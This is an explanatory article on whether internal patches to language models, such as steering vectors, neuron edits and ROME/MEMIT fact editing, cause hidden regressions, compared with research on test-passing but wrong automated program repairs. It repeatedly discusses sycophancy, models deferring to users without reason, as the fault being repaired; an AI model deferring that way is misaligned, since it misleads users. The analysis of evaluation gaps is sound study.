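# Do targeted internal patches to language models cause hidden regressions elsewhere?

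## What an internal patch is and what counts as a hidden regression

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, learned during training. When a model has a specific fault, such as agreeing with users who get a sum wrong, its developers can retrain it on better examples. They can also apply an *internal patch*, which is a small change to the trained model's weights, neurons or activations, meant to correct that one fault.

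Internal patches take less compute than retraining and, in principle, leave the rest of the model unchanged. But the parts of a model serve many functions at once. A patch can fix the fault on the examples its developers tested but not on others, or it can damage an ability that nobody thought to check.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are *transformers*. Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of Italy is", a transformer splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector (a long list of numbers). It then passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*, each of which computes adjustments and adds them to the vectors. The running total at each token's position is the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the position of "is" into a probability for every token that could come next,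 and a good model assigns "Rome" a high probability.

Each layer has two main parts. *Attention heads* carry information between positions, so that something about "Italy" can reach the position of "is". A *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of these models, describe MLPs as often the place where a model retrieves facts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) has another example of the division of labour: attention brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and an MLP combines them into a representation of the bridge itself. If h is the residual stream, layer ℓ does this (leaving out a rescaling step):

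h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))
h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, and every later layer takes the whole sum as its input, so a change in an early layer reaches all the layers after it.

*Weights* are the stored numbers inside the attention heads and MLPs. They stay the same for every input until someone changes them. *Activations* are the values the model computes for a particular input, so they differ between "The capital of Italy is" and "The capital of Peru is". A *neuron* is a single unit of an MLP. It takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a simple non-linear function to get one number, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream.

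### Where a patch can act

A *weight edit* permanently changes stored parameters, so it applies to every later input. It can be very small. In *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) corrected failures in code-writing models by updating as few as one or two neurons. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) targeted *sycophancy*, the tendency to defer to a user without good reason, in two of Google's Gemma models. They identified the roughly 3% of MLP neurons that best predicted sycophantic answers and trained only the weights attached to those neurons.

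Engineers can also change neuron activations while the model runs, without editing its weights. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports doubling the activations of ten neurons in the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B so that it would correct false premises more often.

*Activation steering* adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden activations at run time, instead of acting on single neurons. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed this vector, w, in the standard way, by averaging the activations over examples that show a behaviour and subtracting the average over examples that do not. They then replaced the hidden activation h with h + αw. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it.

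Full retraining, by contrast, can change every weight in the model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that updating all neurons can introduce new failures unrelated to sycophancy. Changing the prompt leaves the model itself unchanged, but it may not fix the fault. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) instructed Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, and the share of right answers it abandoned under an unexplained challenge fell only from 7.9% to 7.3%. An output filter checks or rewrites the finished text but leaves the fault in the model.

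### Why a small change can have a wide effect

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to more than one kind of thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. An engineer who turns down that neuron to fix a problem with dates may also change how the model handles cities.

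Researchers therefore often look for *features*, patterns of activation that correspond to a concept. Many features behave like directions in the space of activations. The *superposition hypothesis* holds that a model encodes more features than its activation space has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model has more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. If two feature directions of length one have a cosine of 0.1 between them, adding 8 units along the first also adds 0.8 units along the second. One such change may not matter, but a steering vector can affect thousands of features at once in this way.

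Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, as Barez and colleagues stress. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that neurons can respond to several things even when the underlying features are perpendicular, because the features do not line up with the neurons. Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. The difference matters for patching because, if the features are perpendicular, a patch along the right direction could change one feature without disturbing others, which a patch to a single neuron could not do. If the features overlap, even a patch along the right direction disturbs the features that overlap with its target.

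McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer, a later layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, saw such compensation across many later layers and in several models, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened the signal from those neurons by degrees and measured what 81 later units contributed to the verdict at each step. For 68 of them the contribution followed a straight line,

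contribution = own + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the incoming signal (1 in the untouched model, 0 when the signal is gone) and γ is a fixed number for each unit. In 52 units γ was negative, so they worked against the signal all along, and weakening the signal released that opposition. In the other 16 it was positive, and they passed the signal on and reinforced it. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output related visibly to words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 need not hold for a model as a whole. Still, a patch to one neuron changes what many later units contribute, and its final effect may be smaller or larger than the edit itself suggests. Finding the part of a model that produces a behaviour does not by itself give control over that behaviour.

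### The vocabulary, with a wrong sum

Suppose a user writes "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and asks what the model thinks. The model gives the right answer when asked neutrally, but here it agrees with the user. To fix this, an engineer writes ten prompts in which a user asserts a wrong sum, and she adjusts a steering vector until the model disagrees in all ten.

These ten prompts are *target tests*, which test the behaviour the patch is meant to change. Her patch is now a *plausible patch*, meaning it passes every test used to accept it. Then another user writes "I believe 18 − 12 = 6", and the patched model disagrees with that too.

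The original model agreed with the correct sum, so this is a *regression*, something the model got right before the patch and gets wrong after it. It is a *hidden regression* because the tests the engineer relied on when she accepted the patch did not reveal it. None of the ten prompts contained a correct sum, so a model that rejects everything would pass them all. The engineer needed *control tests*, which check behaviour that the patch is meant to leave alone. Prompts with correct sums are the nearest controls, and questions about the capital of Italy would be more distant ones. She also needed *held-out tests*, which are tests she could not see while making the patch.

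A *correct patch* removes the fault on every input the specification covers and breaks nothing else. The distinction between plausible and correct patches comes from research on the automatic repair of ordinary software.

Published tests can have the same gap as the engineer's. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested their remedy on 2,500 addition statements, including 1 + 1 = 956446. All the statements were false, so a model that always disagreed would have scored 100%. The remedy was ordinary fine-tuning on a mix of true and false claims. That mix makes blanket disagreement less likely, but the addition test could not have detected it.

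### Two questions about every patch

Evaluating a patch means checking whether the repair extends beyond the tested examples and whether the patch breaks anything else. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) makes this distinction for software. It divides a program's possible inputs into those on which the program behaves wrongly and those on which it behaves correctly. *Incomplete fixing* means that the patch corrects the behavior on only some of the first group. *Regression introduction* means that it breaks the behavior on some of the second. A patch can have either problem or both.

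The invented figures below show this for the sums. Each cell gives the number of right responses out of ten.

| Prompts | Original model | Narrow patch | Blanket patch | Correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target tests: wrong sums used to make the patch | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Held-out target tests: new wrong sums | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Control tests: correct sums | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

All three patches look the same in the first row. The narrow patch has in effect memorised ten sums. It is an *overfitting patch*, which *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) defines as a plausible patch that is not a good general solution to the bug. The blanket patch generalises perfectly to new wrong sums but ruins the model's answers to correct ones. Catching both problems requires testing on new wrong sums, which expose only the narrow patch, and on correct sums, which expose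 only the blanket one. Some recent benchmarks include both checks. For example, one task in *IWIBench* (von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues, 2026) pairs false suggestions with correct ones.

Real patches show the same split. *Perturbation Probing* used 16 false premises to find ten neurons, then doubled those neurons. The model went from correcting 9 of the 16 premises to correcting 14, and from 22 corrections to 36 on 50 held-out prompts. The repair generalised, but the held-out prompts all contained false premises, so scores on them cannot show whether the model had also begun to reject true ones.

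In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from agreeing with users, using a vector computed from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing answers. He presented each topic twice, with the user taking opposite positions. On topics where the unsteered model would agree with either position, such as whether cats are better than dogs, steering cut agreement by 89%. Agreement with false statements, such as that the Earth is flat, was already close to zero and stayed there. The patch would have passed a test limited to these two kinds of topic, but it also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%. When he applied the same vector at a lower strength, agreement with true statements fell by only 3% with a prompt that framed the exchange as a chat between friends, but from 100% to 70% with a neutral prompt. These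 results come from one model. On a second, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the steering was too weak for a meaningful test.

An overall accuracy score can also hide a regression. Lee asked Qwen3-4B multiple-choice questions, challenged each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and recorded the final answer. Steering reduced the share of right answers that the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers that the model corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy stayed the same. Lee found elsewhere that about 66% of this model's first answers were right. At that rate, over 1,000 questions, the unsteered model would lose about 40 right answers after the challenge and gain about 47, while the steered model would lose none and gain about 5. The net gains differ by only a couple of questions, although the steered model had nearly stopped correcting itself.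 Only a *paired comparison*, which runs both versions on the same items and counts repaired and broken ones separately, shows this change. Lee measured this without letting the model reason before its final answer. In his unsteered runs, the model corrected itself far more often when it could reason first.

The trade-off also appears without internal patches. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tests models with a simulated user who tentatively offers the right answer to a question the model got wrong, and reports that training a model to be sceptical of users can make it reject true information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares whole models. When the user endorsed a position, Anthropic's Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5. But when a source described as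 reliable endorsed the position, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5.

A selective repair may nevertheless be possible. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the directions for false agreement and genuine agreement at different depths of a model. In the early layers the two were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had dropped to about 0.07, and steering along one direction left the other behaviour largely unchanged. This may partly explain why Buchan's vector, which he derived from agreement in general at an early layer, affected both kinds of agreement. However, the unsteered model in Vennemeyer and colleagues' main experiment almost never agreed with a false claim, so they could only increase false agreement, whereas repairing a sycophantic model requires reducing it.

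## Automated program repair: patches that passed every test and were wrong

*Automated program repair* uses software tools to fix bugs in ordinary programs. For more than a decade, researchers in this field have been checking whether plausible patches, which pass every test, are also correct. Most plausible patches from the early tools were incorrect, for reasons that partly apply to patches inside language models.

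### How a repair tool searches for a patch

Most of the early tools use *generate-and-validate* repair. An engineer supplies a buggy program and a *test suite*, which is a set of inputs with checks on the program's behaviour. The passing tests describe behaviour to keep, and at least one failing test exposes the bug. The tool runs the suite and records which lines of code run during the failing tests, since the bug probably lies there. It edits the code at one of those lines and runs the suite again. It repeats this with different edits until it finds a plausible patch, meaning one that passes every test, or runs out of time.

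The tools differ mainly in how they search. GenProg deletes statements or copies in statements from elsewhere in the same program. It then keeps and recombines the candidates that pass the most tests, imitating natural selection. RSRepair tries single edits at random, and AE searches without random choices. All three use the test suite to tell good edits from bad ones.

Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders above 100, but the programmer typed the wrong limit:

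```
def total(price):
    if price > 50:           # should be 100
        price = price * 0.9
    return price
```

The suite has two tests, for orders of 20 and 80. The second fails because the program gives a discount that the customer has not earned. A repair tool could make it pass by raising the discount threshold from 50 to 100 or by deleting the discount altogether.

| Order | Right total | Buggy program | Discount deleted | Limit corrected |
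|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (tested) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 (tested) | 80 | 72 | 80 | 80 |
| 200 (not tested) | 180 | 180 | 200 | 180 |

Both patches pass both tests. The deletion fixes the original bug for every order between 50 and 100, so more tests of that bug would not reveal the new error. But it overcharges every customer who spends more than 100, and the original program charged them correctly. A model that learns to disagree with every sum fails in a similar way, because it also rejects the correct ones.

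### What the accepted patches really did

GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the published patches of GenProg, RSRepair and AE. They ran each patched program on the original test inputs, checked whether its output was correct, and then manually examined the patches that passed.

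| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Plausible, but equivalent to one deletion | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

GenProg's five correct patches covered only two of the 105 bugs. (The deletion column also counts patches that make a function return, or the program exit, early.)

Most of the patches had not properly passed the tests. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and did not check the image it produced. For the programming language PHP, the testing script was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched version of PHP. A patch could therefore break the testing script, and a crash of that script could count as a pass.

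Like the deleted discount, the plausible patches broke behavior that the tests didn't check. In one libtiff bug, a safety check against oversized numbers fired when it should not have. The test suite included a case of this error but no case where the check was needed, so the tools removed the check. This reintroduced a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. Patches for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress non-empty files.

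Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see how much the more elaborate searches contributed. It deletes statements, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for three, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for two. With these test suites, a plausible patch was very weak evidence that a bug had been fixed. Kali's wrong patches often pinpointed the line that needed changing, so, as with the neurons in the previous section, locating the source of a fault was easier than correcting it.

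Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues fixed the test scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and ran the tool again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced no patches. One reason is that the edits GenProg could make rarely included a correct patch. Also, for most bugs only one test failed before patching, so the number of tests passed gave the search little indication of which edits were closer to a fix.

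### Scoring patches on tests the tool had not seen

Qi and colleagues judged each patch by reading it. Also in 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues used held-out tests instead, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They collected 998 buggy programs that students had submitted for six assignments in an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the assignment's requirements and one that a tool generated from a reference solution. GenProg and RSRepair built patches using the instructor's tests, and Smith and colleagues held out the generated tests to score the patches. The median patch from each repair tool passed 75% of the held-out tests.

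They also gave the tools random subsets of the instructor's tests, from a quarter of the suite to all of it. Patches built with more tests did better on the held-out suite, and patches built with the instructor's tests generalised much better than those built with generated tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, both tools tended to break more held-out tests than they fixed. Such a program has few faults left to repair and a lot of working behaviour that a patch can break, as does a capable language model with one specific fault. The students did no better than the tools, as their own fixes also overfitted to the instructor's tests.

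These were tiny programs, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines. *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects* (Motwani, Soto and colleagues) repeated the exercise on 357 bugs from five real Java projects, using GenProg, RSRepair and two other tools, Par and SimFix. Each tool found patches for between 10.6% and 19.0% of the bugs. To score the patches, they generated large independent test suites for 71 of the bugs. The share of patches that passed every independent test ranged from 13.8% for Par to 46.1% for SimFix.

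Programs with these patches passed about 96% of the independent tests on average, but the unpatched programs had passed 98.3%. An engineer who saw only the score after patching would think the patches were good. Motwani and colleagues compared each program before and after its best patch and found that 39 of 137 patches broke more tests than they fixed, and another 50 brought no improvement.

Motwani and colleagues found that test suites with higher coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run, went with slightly *worse* patches, although the effect was extremely small. Larger suites helped a little. Smith and colleagues had used suite size as a stand-in for coverage, while Motwani and colleagues measured coverage directly and took size into account. A test can run a line of code without detecting that the line did the wrong thing, as the libtiff scripts show.

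### What extra tests can and cannot catch

It is hard to catch the wrong patches that weak tests let through by automatically generating more tests, because each test needs an *oracle*, a way to tell whether the output is right. A computer can generate thousands of inputs for the shop's program, but it cannot determine which orders deserve a discount.

Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017), in *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, avoided the problem by checking only for faults that are wrong in any program. Their tool, Opad, makes random changes to existing test inputs and watches for crashes and memory errors. It rejects a patch if the patched program fails on an input that the buggy program handled:

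number of new failures = |passed before ∩ failed after|

A patch is rejected if the number is above zero. Simply counting the failures after the patch would not work, because the program may contain other bugs that the patch was never meant to fix.

Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches. That total overstates how well Opad works across bugs, because 248 of the 321 came from a single libtiff bug, for which one tool had produced 238 wrong patches. On all the other bugs, Opad caught 73 of 179, or about 41%. It also rejected the correct patches for three bugs. In one of these, the original fault had always stopped the program before it reached an outdated check. The correct patch let the program run further, and the check then made it crash. When Yang and colleagues connected Opad to the repair tool SPR, which continued searching after each rejection, the number of bugs with a correct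 patch rose from 11 to 12.

A second approach generates tests by running the buggy program and recording its output as the expected answer. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an addition function that subtracts whenever the first number is 10. The recorded answer for 5 + 5 is 10, which is correct, but for 10 + 8 it is 2, so any correct patch will fail that test.

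They applied generated tests to two Java repair tools. With a Java version of GenProg, they gathered several plausible patches for each bug and chose the one that failed the fewest generated tests. For 22 bugs the tool's original patch was wrong, and the method never found a correct one in 30 runs per bug. For five bugs the original patch was correct, but for four of these the method sometimes replaced it with a wrong one. For one bug, this happened in 25 of 30 runs. The patch that changes the least can also leave most of the bug in place. With the other tool, Nopol, they discarded generated tests that contradicted the human-written ones. The method corrected one of 39 wrong patches, and did so in 21 of 30 runs.

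Yu and colleagues (2018) explained why the benefit was so uneven. Tests generated from a program's current behaviour can catch regressions on inputs it already handles correctly, but they can't show the right output for inputs the bug affects, because that behaviour has to change. As a result, the Nopol method reduced regressions for 16 of 19 bugs but did almost nothing for patches that fixed only part of a fault.

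### Patches written by language models

Language models now write many patches for ordinary programs. They do not depend on copying and deleting statements, which might make wrong patches less common. Developers often test these models on SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from Python projects, each paired with the human developers' fix and some of the tests they wrote.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined the accepted patches of three systems on a 500-task version of SWE-bench. For each task, the benchmark ran only the test files that the human fix had changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. They then had a language model write tests that would pass with the human fix and fail with the model's patch, or the reverse. These tests showed that 29.6% of the accepted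 patches behaved differently from the human fix. A difference is not always an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They found four correct and 22 certainly wrong, half of the 22 because of regressions, and could not decide on the other 51. If the sample is typical, at least 11% of the accepted patches were wrong.

One of the regressions looks much like those of 2015. SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, was rejecting ordinary points with an error about imaginary coordinates, but only when a certain setting was off. The model's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever that setting was off. SymPy then accepted ordinary points again, but it also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it was supposed to reject.

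Stronger tests have since raised the estimate. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that deliberately writes plausible but wrong patches, then generates tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of the evidence, these tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. Some of these rejections may be mistaken. Before the main evaluation, the method's developers found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the human fix, and they revised or removed those tests. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores a test suite on whether it accepts correct patches as well as whether it rejects wrong ones, using 82,579 candidate patches. It notes that a suite can fail on the buggy program, pass on the human fix, and still accept other patches that are wrong and reject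 others that are correct.

Models also tend to leave out control tests when they write their own tests. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that coding agents check what a function should do but rarely what should stay unchanged. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming mail. It chose a case in which all the messages had already been seen, so the correct result was zero. The test still passed when the benchmark replaced the function with one that always returns zero.

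The size of an edit is a poor guide to the damage it does. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures *precision*, roughly the share of a model's changed lines that the repair needed. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1% of programs with a precision of only 39.7%, even though it was told to change as little as possible. Yet the paper estimates that only 1.85% of the patches that passed were wrong. Most of the programs were short and self-contained, with artificial bugs, so this figure is weak evidence about large projects, but it does show that an edit can change many more lines than necessary and still be correct.

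Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, found more damage from small edits than from large ones. They asked two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to look for bugs in C++ programs and fix them, round after round. The models saw no test results and had no memory of earlier rounds. The programs were 40 submissions to each of 20 competition problems, some correct and some not. The researchers measured a repair rate α, the chance that a wrong program becomes correct in one round, and a damage rate β, the chance that a correct program becomes wrong. These are the rates in runs that began with a correct program, with no randomness in the models' output:

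| Model and type of edit | Repair rate α | Damage rate β |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one small edit per round | 6.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini, whole program rewritten | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| Qwen, one small edit per round | 4.1% | 42.4% |
| Qwen, whole program rewritten | 1.6% | 9.9% |

Whether such a fixer helps depends on what it is applied to. If a share p of the programs is already correct, one round repairs α(1 − p) of them all and breaks βp, so it does net harm whenever

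p > α / (α + β).

For Gemini's small edits, the threshold is about 17%. At these rates, a round on 100 programs, half of them correct, would repair about three and break about 15. The balance was better in some settings. When Gemini rewrote whole programs in runs that began with a wrong one, its repair rate of 10.1% exceeded its damage rate of 7.3%. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that rewriting the whole program lets a model keep its logic consistent, whereas a small edit may require further edits elsewhere. The models also sometimes reversed their own edits. In one program, Gemini changed a length from l − k + 1 to l − k, then changed it back in the next round.

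The researchers also tried an internal patch on Qwen. They computed a steering vector by contrasting programs the model judged buggy with programs it judged correct. Subtracting half of this vector stopped the model from breaking any correct programs, but also stopped it from repairing buggy ones. In a demonstration that subtracted slightly more of the vector, the model reported no bug in a program that printed "Hello, Word!" The patch had made the model less likely to edit programs without making it any better at recognising bugs.

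These damage rates may not be typical of current coding agents, because both models were small and well behind the best of 2026, and a developer would normally let a model run tests between rounds. But the threshold formula does not depend on the model, and it explains why Smith and colleagues' tools did the most harm to the programs that needed the least repair.

### How far the comparison with model patches holds

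A patch to a program and a patch inside a language model can fail in the same two ways, but programs are easier to check in some respects. A program can have a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what it must do. In the experiment reported in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers used a tool that proves whether a program meets its specification, so the researchers could determine whether a fix was correct without relying on tests. An error in the specification or the prover could still make that verdict wrong. Nobody can write down the right response to every prompt, so nobody can prove that a patch to a language model preserves those responses. Many programs lack a full specification too, which is one reason Wang and colleagues had to leave 51 patches undecided.

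Programs also have parts that an engineer can examine separately. To find differences in behaviour, Wang and colleagues traced which functions call the patched code and aimed their tests at those. But a patch inside a transformer can affect every later layer, and there is no list of callers for identifying which abilities are at risk. Coverage has no settled equivalent either, since nearly all of a model's weights take part in nearly every answer. Crashes, the signal Opad can detect most easily, are mostly missing too, because a damaged model usually keeps producing fluent text.

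Test cases are easier to get for language models than for programs. Opad could generate up to 31,904 inputs for one bug but could not determine the right output for any of them. A language model accepts any text, and researchers already have large collections of questions with known answers, so they can run thousands of these on the original and the patched model without writing new tests. Where no answer key exists, the original model can serve as the oracle for control tests, as the buggy program did for Yu and colleagues. As with their addition function, the comparison will count a correction as a regression if the original model was wrong.

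## Rewriting single facts in a model's weights

Facts are convenient for testing internal patches because most have a known right answer. Suppose a company changes its chief executive after a model is trained. A weight edit should make the model give the new name however a user phrases the question, without changing the rest of its knowledge. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Many later methods reuse its mathematics.

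### How ROME chooses a layer

To find where a model recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run they saved all the activations. In the second they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from predicting "Seattle". In the third they kept the noise but restored one saved activation, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned. They repeated the third run for every layer and position in the prompt.

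Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring an MLP's contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

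### The rank-one update

At each token, an MLP's neurons compute a vector k, the *key*. The MLP multiplies the key by a weight matrix W to produce a *value*, Wk, and adds it to the residual stream. ROME treats W as a store of key–value pairs, where the key represents a subject and the value encodes properties of that subject. Changing the Space Needle's stored location to Paris takes three steps.

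1. ROME computes the subject's key, k\*, by averaging the keys at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of short random texts that end in that name.
2. It searches for a value, v\*, that would make the model continue the prompt with "Paris". The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains a tower.
3. It replaces W with a matrix Ŵ that returns v\* for k\*:

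Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here v\* − Wk\* is the change the edit must make to the subject's value, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use. ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The added term is called "rank-one" because it is one column times one row. Of all the matrices that return exactly v\* for k\*, the edited matrix disturbs the stored values least, measured by total squared error.

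It still disturbs some of them. For any other key k, the value changes by

Ŵk − Wk = s(v\* − Wk\*), where s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

For the edited subject s is 1. For another subject it is zero only if that subject's key has no overlap with C⁻¹k\*.

In a small example, each value is a pair of numbers, the support for "Seattle" and the support for "Paris". Every key has length one and C is the identity matrix, so s is the dot product of two keys. The Space Needle's key returns (2, 0) before the edit and (0, 2) after it, a change of (−2, 2). The key for Pike Place Market, which is also in Seattle, has a dot product of 0.1 with the Space Needle's key and also returned (2, 0) before the edit. It receives a tenth of the change, (−0.2, 0.2), and now returns (1.8, 0.2), so the model would still place the market in Seattle.

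Suppose an engineer now edits the model to place five more Seattle landmarks in Paris. Their keys are perpendicular to each other and to the Space Needle's, but each overlaps the market's key by 0.1. The market's value is now (0.8, 1.2), which favours Paris, even though nobody edited the market. A check after any of the first few edits would have found nothing wrong.

### Editing thousands of facts at once

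Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended ROME to many facts in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their method, MEMIT, puts the keys of all the new facts into a matrix K₁ and the values they should return into a matrix M₁. It then adds to W the update

Δ = R K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = M₁ − WK₁.

R holds the changes that the new facts need. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over keys from sample text, multiplied by a weight λ, typically 15,000. ROME forces the new value to be exact, whereas MEMIT allows small errors on both new and old facts. A larger λ protects the old facts more. MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

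After MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch, the model answered 96.7% of the edited prompts correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, accuracy was 21.0% on the edited prompts and 0.9% on the unrelated facts.

### The standard tests and what they leave out

Researchers usually score a fact edit in three ways. *Efficacy* is a target test on the prompt used for the edit. The *paraphrase* score is a held-out target test on other wordings of the same question. *Specificity* is a control test on facts that the edit should not change.

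Whether a test detects damage depends partly on its control facts. One common dataset, zsRE, draws them at random. Nearly every method that Meng and colleagues tried scored about 24% on them, as did the unedited model, so they concluded that the score was not a sensitive measure of damage. They then built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to write into a model, with control questions about neighbouring subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% for efficacy and 96.4% for paraphrases, while the score for neighbouring subjects fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% efficacy but cut the neighbouring-subject score to 40.4%.

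These scores can make an edit look more successful than it is. CounterFact counts an edit as successful when the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would give a different answer from both. The neighbour questions all repeat the edited question for other subjects, so they don't test whether the edit changed other facts about the same subject. The three scores also don't measure whether the model applies the consequences of the new fact, such as placing the Space Needle in France after an edit moves it to Paris. Meng and colleagues noted that even the reversed statement, that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle, needs its own edit.

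### Overfitting to the new answer

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) filled some of these gaps in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*. In one example, they change the founder of Microsoft from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs, then ask questions that mention Microsoft or founding but have a different right answer. Some are *multi-hop* questions, which require both the new fact and a second one. The table gives the share of questions on which GPT-J gave the right answer a higher probability than the answer the edit inserted.

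| Type of question | Example | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, other subject | Who is the founder of Amazon? | 84.3% | 79.6% | 82.1% |
| Other question, same subject | When was Microsoft founded? | 80.4% | 6.8% | 17.7% |
| Multi-hop | Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 94.2% | 34.9% | 50.5% |

The first row corresponds to CounterFact's specificity test, and only there do the edited models appear undamaged. On multi-hop questions, ROME raised the average probability of the inserted answer from 0.27% to 41.03%, even when that answer was a person's name and the question asked for a university. It also raised the probability of the right answer from 5.2% to 18.0%, so the new fact had some influence on later steps.

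The way ROME builds its key helps explain the second row. A transformer processes text from left to right, so its computation at the last token of "Microsoft" cannot depend on whether the sentence goes on to mention the founder or the founding date. The key therefore identifies only the subject, and the new value enters the residual stream every time the model processes "Microsoft". Only later layers can restrict the new value to questions about the founder, and ROME's search for v\* includes almost nothing to make them do so.

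Zhang and colleagues found that adding paraphrases of the edited sentence to MEMIT's training examples made the overfitting worse, while adding other facts about the same subject reduced it. Their own remedy, Learn the Inference, pushes the edited model's internal states towards those of an unedited model given the new fact in its prompt. It raised ROME's score from 6.8% to 28.4% on other questions about the subject and from 34.9% to 69.8% on multi-hop questions, but lowered the paraphrase score by three points.

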